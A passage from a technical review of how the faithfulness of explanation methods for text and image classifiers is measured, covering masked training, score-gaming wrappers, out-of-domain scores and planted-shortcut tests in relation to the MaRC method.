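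The image experiments in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* show more clearly how much depends on the particular network. They use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The search keeps the 5% of pixels that best preserve a network's prediction and blanks out the rest. One network classified 94.8% of these masked images correctly, about the same share as for the complete images. Four people averaged 19.2% on 100 of the masked images, where guessing would give 10%. A second network with the same design and training data, but a different random starting point, classified only 25.8% of the first network's masked images correctly. This supports Hase and colleagues' worry about initialisation, because the masks evidently depended on one training run as well as on the photographs' content.

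However, new networks trained only on such 5% selections reached 92% to 95% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 50% to 54% for random selections. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* therefore argues that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns. If a classifier relies on such patterns, a faithful rationale should look like nonsense to people, and a method that favours sensible-looking rationales will mislead them. This could be a problem for MaRC, because its designers favoured continuous passages and chose its settings by how coherent the explanations looked.

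But the retraining result has another possible explanation. The search chose the pixels to preserve a prediction the original network had already made, so their positions could encode the category, like L2X's single pixel. The new networks could have learned this code from the selections they trained on. The second network hadn't trained on those selections and did badly, which fits this explanation but also the paper's view that different networks learn different patterns.

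### Training the classifier with blanks

Feng and colleagues tried to fix the classifier instead of the explanation method. They shortened all the training examples and trained the network further, rewarding correct answers on the full examples and uncertainty on the shortened ones. Reduction then stopped at an average of 4.97 words instead of 2.27 in reading comprehension, but only 2.20 instead of 1.50 in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy hardly changed on either task. The extra training reduced the problem, but many of the selections were still very short.

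Hase and colleagues train the classifier on masked texts as well as ordinary ones. For each text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, and the classifier has to predict the label for both. Jethani and colleagues trained EVAL-X similarly, but EVAL-X is a separate evaluator, whereas Hase and colleagues train the classifier that makes the decisions.

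This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The largest drop was 1.46 points, on a clinical trials dataset, while accuracy on a fact-checking dataset rose by 0.06 points. When Hase and colleagues then removed random words, the retrained classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The choice of filler also no longer mattered much, as expected if the classifiers had learned what each filler meant.

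The retrained classifiers often got worse sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. On yes-or-no questions, the best comprehensiveness score found by random search fell from 0.558 to 0.316. Hase and colleagues think the earlier scores were too good because it is easy to find an unfamiliar input that sends a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1. But training a classifier to predict the label from a few words should also make it less sensitive to removing words, which would lower comprehensiveness even if the earlier scores were sound. The sufficiency scores on sentence pairs are better evidence for their view. The best score for ordinary classifiers was −0.017, which means they were slightly more confident about fragments than about the full text. The best score for the retrained classifiers was 0.142, apparently because they had learned from training on fragments that a few words are often not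 enough to determine the answer.

The training masks were random, whereas an explanation method picks words for their effect on the output, so its masks could still be unlike those used to retrain the classifier. Hase and colleagues considered training on real explanations, but this could have required up to 1,000 times as many classifier runs. They tried it in limited ways, such as only in the last round of training, and the scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary classifiers.

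### MaRC's nearest relative against random search

Hase and colleagues used both kinds of classifier to compare explanation methods. Their gradient search, the method most like MaRC, gives each word a score, draws a yes-or-no mask from these scores, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the kept words preserve the prediction. Random search tries many random masks of a fixed size and keeps the one with the best score. Each method could run the classifier about 1,000 times per explanation. The table gives results for the retrained classifiers. PLS stands for Parallel Local Search, which improves ten random masks through small changes.

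| Dataset | Suff., gradient | Suff., random | Suff., PLS | Comp., gradient | Comp., random | Comp., PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 0.340 | 0.154 | 0.142 | 0.494 | 0.846 | 0.862 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.017 | −0.025 | −0.035 | 0.177 | 0.316 | 0.478 |
| Clinical trials | −0.076 | −0.127 | −0.203 | 0.181 | 0.265 | 0.387 |
| Fact-checking | 0.026 | −0.012 | −0.037 | 0.114 | 0.188 | 0.241 |
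| Reading comprehension | −0.007 | −0.060 | −0.098 | 0.114 | 0.222 | 0.270 |

Gradient search did worse than random search on every dataset and both scores, and also with the ordinary classifiers. LIME beat gradient search in 19 of 20 comparisons, but it had nearly 1,000 runs here instead of the 50 that Brinner and Zarrieß gave it. Only Parallel Local Search consistently beat random search. On film-review sentences so short that a computer could check every possible mask, Parallel Local Search found the best mask or came extremely close.

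MaRC might do better than gradient search, a related method, because its loss includes a term for the removed words and it doesn't need to draw random yes-or-no masks. As Hase and colleagues describe it, gradient search uses a loss that concerns only the kept words, so nothing directly encourages it to find all the evidence. It also aims to keep 5% of the words whatever length the score tests, while random search and Parallel Local Search optimise the reported score itself at each length.

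Still, the result shows that a gradient search can be a poor use of 1,000 classifier runs. MaRC easily beat a random ranking on the film reviews, but that is a much weaker baseline than random search, which tries hundreds of selections and keeps the best. Brinner and Zarrieß didn't compare MaRC with random search, although that comparison would take little compute and would test whether MaRC's optimisation is worth the effort.

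Hase and colleagues also tried a trained explainer in early experiments, but left it out of their main comparison because it did far worse than gradient search. This is weak evidence against trained explainers, since they give no figures and L2E-MaRC did better than the search it imitated. It does suggest that training a network to produce masks doesn't reliably improve on a search.

### A classifier built for testing explanations

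Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) developed the training idea further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* and checked more carefully whether it worked. They left half of each batch unmasked and masked the other half, with a new masking rate between 0% and 100% drawn for each text. On 16 datasets, this didn't lower RoBERTa's performance on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Some runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed on two artificial question-answering datasets, at worst three out of five.

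The first test used texts in which every word was masked. Only the length of the text remains, so a reasonable classifier should do at least as well as the baseline of always guessing the most common category. Ordinary classifiers did worse than this baseline on average, which shows that they weren't treating the mask symbol as empty. Classifiers trained with masks did about as well as the baseline.

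Their second test records the network's internal values for randomly masked validation texts, then calculates how unusual the values for a newly masked text are. Madsen and colleagues masked the test texts in the order given by each explanation method, which addresses the difference between random and chosen masks. With very few exceptions, the masked texts produced normal values in classifiers trained with masks, but they often produced unusual values in ordinary classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that there are none.

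They then masked the most important 10% of words, recalculated the importance of the rest, and repeated this until no words were left. The score is how far performance fell below that for random masking, averaged over all the steps. On film-review sentences, the plain gradient scored 12.2%, integrated gradients 31.8% and occlusion of single words 51.6%. Zhou and Shah's beam search, which looks for the masking order that does the most damage, scored 56.4%. Occlusion's score is more informative because it came close to beam search's without optimising what the test measures.

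These explanations need no trained extractor, and the classifier has learned to handle the masked texts used to produce them. But Madsen and colleagues didn't run the same test on ordinary classifiers because they consider its results invalid there. Their experiments therefore show that the explanations can be measured properly on classifiers trained to handle masked texts, but give only indirect evidence that they are more faithful than those for ordinary classifiers.

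### Tuning a classifier to its own masks

Random masking has to prepare a classifier for every possible selection. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, prepare it only for the masks that a search finds. Their method, distractor erasure tuning, starts with a copy f of the original network f₀ and masks that keep everything. It then alternates between two steps:

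1. Search for a small mask for each image, minimising (size of the mask) + λ₁ · |f(image) − f(masked image)|. Round the mask values to 0 or 1.
2. Adjust the network, minimising |f(image) − f(masked image)| + λ₂ · |f₀(image) − f(image)|.

The second step trains the network to ignore blanked-out regions while keeping its predictions on complete images close to the original network's. For instance, if the network recognises a camel by its hump and the sand, blanking out the sky should then leave its prediction unchanged.

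Bhalla and colleagues tested the method only on images. In one experiment, they added a faint patch of noise to every healthy chest X-ray, and the original network learned to rely entirely on it. The overlap between the masks and the patch was 0.821, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.528 for the best of four gradient-based methods. On handwritten digits among distracting marks, the overlaps were 0.461 and 0.389. Across three datasets, the tuned network gave the same answer as the original on 99.5% to 100% of complete images.

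Despite that agreement, the two networks could still use different evidence. If an image contains two cues that are each enough to classify it, tuning could make the network depend on only one, and the mask would then describe the tuned network but not the original. The theorem behind the method assumes that the evidence isn't redundant in this way. More reassuringly, the masks also generally did better than the gradient methods when Bhalla and colleagues tested them on the original network.

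The second step carries another risk because training the network on masks chosen for each image brings back the feedback that lets an extractor and predictor develop a code. A mask's position could come to signal the category, even though a search produces the mask. The high overlap on the X-rays suggests that this didn't happen there. The random masks used by Hase and colleagues and by Madsen and colleagues don't carry this risk, because they contain no information about the label.

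### A changed classifier instead of a trained extractor

None of these remedies trains an extractor, so they are consistent with Brinner and Zarrieß's conclusion as worded. But they lose MaRC's advantage of explaining a classifier without changing it. A rationale found after masked training explains the new classifier, just as a rationale from FRESH explains FRESH's new predictor.

For someone who hasn't yet chosen a classifier, an average loss of 0.7 points is modest. It is smaller than the one to nine points that FRESH loses in F1, and the classifier can still use the whole text. The remedies are much less useful for explaining a decision that an existing classifier has already made. Madsen and colleagues say that their method is not post-hoc and that developers have to plan for it in advance. Distractor erasure tuning comes closer to explaining such a decision because it imitates the original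 network, but it needs the full training data, and its masks still come from a modified copy.

It is not yet known how much MaRC depends on unfamiliar inputs, but an experiment could test this. One could train a second film-review classifier on randomly padded texts, run MaRC on both classifiers, and compare the rationales for reviews to which both give the same label. The control would need several ordinary classifiers trained from different starting points, since their rationales may differ from one another anyway.

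## Do the scores agree with tests whose right answer is known?

Even if a classifier handled blanked-out text perfectly, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would be a partly circular test of MaRC and Shapley sampling. Both methods are designed to target nearly what the two scores measure, and MaRC's search uses the same padding symbol as the scores. A good score therefore partly shows that the method works as designed.

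As an extreme case, Zhou and Shah prove that no other method can beat occlusion on one simple test of faithfulness, which removes the top-ranked word and checks whether the prediction changes. Occlusion can't be beaten because it ranks each word by how far the probability drops without it. They contrast this test with the way researchers test classifiers, which relies on correct labels that the classifier doesn't have. The faithfulness scores use no hidden information, so anyone who can run the classifier can compute a ranking's score in advance and look for a ranking that scores better.

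### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah recommend doing this. Their beam search, run on a RoBERTa classifier for film-review sentences, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best existing method they tested. The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one partial ranking at each step took 0.4 seconds and still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717. But the sentences averaged only 19 words. Each step tries every remaining word, so a 400-word review would need over 400 times as many classifier runs.

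They then looked for signs that the search had merely exploited the two scores. On another measure, the share of words they had to remove before the prediction changed, beam search again did best, with 25.2% against LIME's 28.1%. They also shuffled the rankings with random noise, because a ranking that depended on a few lucky combinations of words should do much worse when the order changes. Beam search lost slightly more than the other methods but still did best.

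The additional measures also delete words and record what the classifier does, so they can't show whether deletion is a good test.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia and colleagues raised the scores while leaving the explanations alone. They put a wrapper around a trained classifier. The wrapper contains a second network, which learns to tell complete reviews from rationales on their own and from reviews with the rationale missing. It then works as follows:

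1. If the review is complete, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output.
2. If the text is a rationale for "positive", it returns a probability of 1 for "positive".
3. If the text is a review without its rationale for "positive", it returns a probability of 0 for "positive".

"Negative" works the same way. Suppose the original classifier gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 after the rationale is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper changes the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, even though the prediction and the rationale for the complete review don't change.

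The table shows the results on full film reviews, where each rationale was the top 10% of words. The F1 score was 92.4 throughout.

| Source of the rationale | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words scored higher on the wrapped classifier than any method did on the original. The ranking of the three real methods also changed, with attention moving from last to first, but each method had its own wrapper, so they weren't compared on the same classifier. Sufficiency changed much less because the original classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the rationale.

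The scores changed because of how the wrapped classifier treats texts that it would never receive in normal use. It first checks whether words are missing, which arguably makes it a different model, but that check should give the same result for every complete review, so it can't explain why one is positive and another negative.

Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, and MaRC's classifier had none, so the result doesn't show that MaRC's own scores are inflated. It gives more reason for caution about comparisons between models, especially when training has shaped how a model responds to missing words. For example, the penalties in Chan and colleagues' UNIREX framework could encourage a milder version of the same behaviour.

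### Scores on unfamiliar text

The scores can also rise without anyone trying to raise them. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on others. The explanations' scores often went up on the unfamiliar text, although the researchers had expected the explanations to become less faithful. The scores of random rankings went up too, even though those rankings can't have become more faithful.

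The next table shows results for a classifier they trained on Yelp reviews. Sufficiency is the rescaled version, in which higher is better. Scaled attention, the best of their five post-hoc methods, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Test texts | Classifier's F1 | Scaled attention | Random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 96.9 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.8 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
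| Full film reviews | 88.6 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The method's raw score is much higher on film-review sentences than on Yelp reviews, but its lead over a random ranking is smaller. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method on new kinds of text only if it beats a random ranking there. In one of their tests, with a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, plain attention and another standard method had lower comprehensiveness than random words. They measured only accuracy for select-then-predict models, because they consider such models faithful by design, so their study doesn't compare the two approaches either.

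In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) divided each score by the score of a random ranking and tested classifiers on texts written after their training data. Scaled attention again did best. LIME did not beat the random ranking, although it was the strongest existing method in Zhou and Shah's experiment.

They also used post-hoc methods to choose the snippets for FRESH. They expected methods with good sufficiency scores to give FRESH good snippets, but the sufficiency scores conflicted with FRESH's results, and they concluded that sufficiency isn't trustworthy. The conflict alone doesn't fully support that conclusion, because FRESH's new predictor can learn from words that the original classifier ignored.

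### Choosing between measures that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, think such conflicts are to be expected. They prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the ambiguity of highlighting, not to a flaw in either score. Highlighting a passage could mean that the classifier's prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to support it, and each claim needs its own test.

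Their main example is the notice American lenders must send, with the principal reasons, when they refuse credit. Suppose a model compares an applicant with someone it approved. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Overdue payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the overdue payments and the inquiries.

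Applying the two faithfulness scores to this example, with risk points instead of probabilities, gives:

| Reasons named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Short history, overdue payments | 6.5 | 7 |
| Short history, heavy use of credit | 5.5 | 4 |

Sufficiency favours the same notice as the Shapley method, while comprehensiveness favours one that includes the short history. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, correcting it would remove 4 points. Correcting the credit history would also remove 4, and no other single correction would remove as many. An applicant who received the Shapley notice would have no reason to check the record of credit use.

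Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't always better. When two problems each trigger the same penalty, this method, like occlusion, gives neither any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a universal measure. They ask whoever chooses a measure to justify it by the purpose of the explanation and the rules that apply to it.

A developer who suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut needs to know whether it relied on certain words. Researchers can test claims about this more directly by creating a classifier that they already know relies on particular words.

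### Planting the answer

In a planted-feature test, researchers alter the training data so that a model can succeed only by using a feature they added, then check whether the explanations identify that feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of explanation methods, notes that this gives a known answer about what the model relies on, which human highlights can't provide. The test could also get around the main obstacle to comparing MaRC with trained extractors, which is that an ordinary classifier and a rationale model's predictor may react differently to missing words. If both have to use the same planted word, the same rationale is correct for both.

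In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) built a test with a known right answer for rationale models. They gave beer reviews new labels at random, so the original text no longer predicted the label. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model that didn't use the articles would be right about half the time, so one that is right more than 97% of the time must be using them.

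They trained Lei and colleagues' model and HardKuma on these reviews, setting a target for the share of words each should select. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, and the targets ranged from 7% to 15%. Both models found the articles almost perfectly, except that with the 7% target HardKuma tended to pick the first few words of the review.

In a second, harder test, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. Both models still selected almost only articles, but Lei and colleagues' model in particular missed some of the informative ones and picked uninformative ones instead. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its noisy training method, REINFORCE, is the cause. They assume that the predictor doesn't use the uninformative articles, but the test can't rule out that the positions of these articles carry a code.

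Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights on the altered reviews, using a classifier with no extractor. Across 11 training runs of the first test, articles received 10.3% of the attention on average, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The trained extractors did clearly better, but attention in one small network does not represent MaRC or Shapley sampling well.

They tested stronger post-hoc methods only on photographs of birds, which they blurred, brightened or marked in other ways to reveal the new label. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best of the five methods. On average, it gave 69% of the credit to the altered regions, which covered about 40% of the picture and should have received close to 100%. The methods were usually better at detecting a watermark than its absence, even when the classifier relied on the absence.

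These results look worse than those of the rationale models, but the tests differed in almost everything besides the method. The rationale models also had favourable conditions. Their target lengths were close to the share of words that were articles, and Zhou and colleagues had removed the usual penalty on scattered selections because the articles were scattered.

### Rankings that change with the model

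In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran a larger test of post-hoc methods on text. They added made-up words to film reviews and online comments and made the labels depend only on those words. The simplest shortcut was a single word. In a second version, the word counted only if another special word was also present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two words. These versions imitate shortcuts in real data. For example, earlier research found that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10".

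They mixed the altered texts with ordinary ones and checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. These classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new altered texts, while classifiers trained without the shortcuts were 50% accurate. They then measured precision, here the share of the planted words that a method ranked at the very top, so a score of 0.5 on a two-word shortcut often means the method found only one of the words.

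The table averages results over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Gradient size is the plain gradient method. Integrated gradients appears twice because its result depends on which uninformative text it starts from.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked versions | 0.83 | 0.85 |
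| Integrated gradients, starting from a mask or unknown-word symbol | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from padding | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The simplest method was the best for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Its success with BERT is surprising because gradients can miss a decisive word when the output is already near its maximum. Results also varied with the shortcut. Multiplying the gradient by the word's representation found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 on one of the two-word versions. These figures come from one training run per classifier, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

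With BERT, integrated gradients had far lower precision with padding as the filler than with the mask symbol. Like integrated gradients, MaRC's search passes through blends of words and padding. MaRC might not have the same problem, because it adjusts its mask according to the classifier's output, while integrated gradients only adds up gradients along a fixed path. Even so, the result is a reason to try other fillers in MaRC.

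### Do good scores predict success on planted words?

Zhou and Shah come closest to answering this, because their experiments include both kinds of test. They added a telling word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", to film-review sentences with random labels. In other versions, they added a sentence or changed common words and punctuation throughout the text. They made each type of change to either both categories or only one, which gave six tests. The table compares average precision on these tests with the scores on an ordinary film-review classifier.

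| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Precision on planted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| Gradient size | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.65 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.20 |

The scores agreed roughly with the planted-word test. The three methods with the highest comprehensiveness also found the planted words best, and every method easily beat a random ranking on both tests. But beam search, which had scored better than LIME, was no better at finding the planted words. Optimising the scores improved them without making the method better, on average, at finding what the classifier used. The mismatch was larger for gradient size, which had by far the worst scores here apart from the random ranking but was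 nearly perfect in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT.

Beam search did best when Zhou and Shah added a sentence to only one category, with a precision of 0.92 to LIME's 0.84. Deleting that sentence makes the text an ordinary example of the other category, so the prediction changes. When both categories had added sentences, beam search's precision was 0.67 and LIME's was 0.72. Deleting one category's sentence doesn't add the other's, and the classifier's reaction is harder to interpret. MaRC's masks can't add the other category's sentence either.

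Some apparent failures may not be mistakes. If the classifier recognises "A total waste of time" from the word "waste" alone, a method that ignores the other four words is right but loses precision. The same applies to the beer reviews, where a single article reveals the label. Only in the one-word shortcuts is it certain which word the classifier used.

Planted shortcuts are also much simpler than ordinary evidence. They determine the label by themselves, whereas a classifier reading the *Life* review has to weigh praise for the actors against a remark about a dreadful earlier film. A method could find a made-up word every time and still handle that review badly. Failing the test is more informative, because a method that misses a single decisive word is unlikely to do better with subtler evidence. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers plant a feature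 in their own data, train their own type of model on it, and check that their explanation method finds it.

### An untested case

None of the experiments described here tests MaRC on texts where the right answer is known. Brinner and Zarrieß evaluated it with human highlights and the two faithfulness scores. Namazov and colleagues used similar scores, the classifier's F1 score on masked texts, and the judgement of legal experts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a later study that plants a shortcut in film reviews, applies LIME, integrated gradients and HTA, but not MaRC. None of these studies compares a mask search with a trained extractor on the same altered texts.

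Of the methods tested, beam search is the most similar to MaRC, since both look for words that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when removed. Its results suggest that MaRC would usually find a single planted word, but two could be harder to find. Bastings and colleagues placed theirs up to 50 words apart, and MaRC's smoothing raises the mask values around any word it keeps. The neighbours of the first planted word might therefore rank above the second planted word, even if the prediction depended on both.
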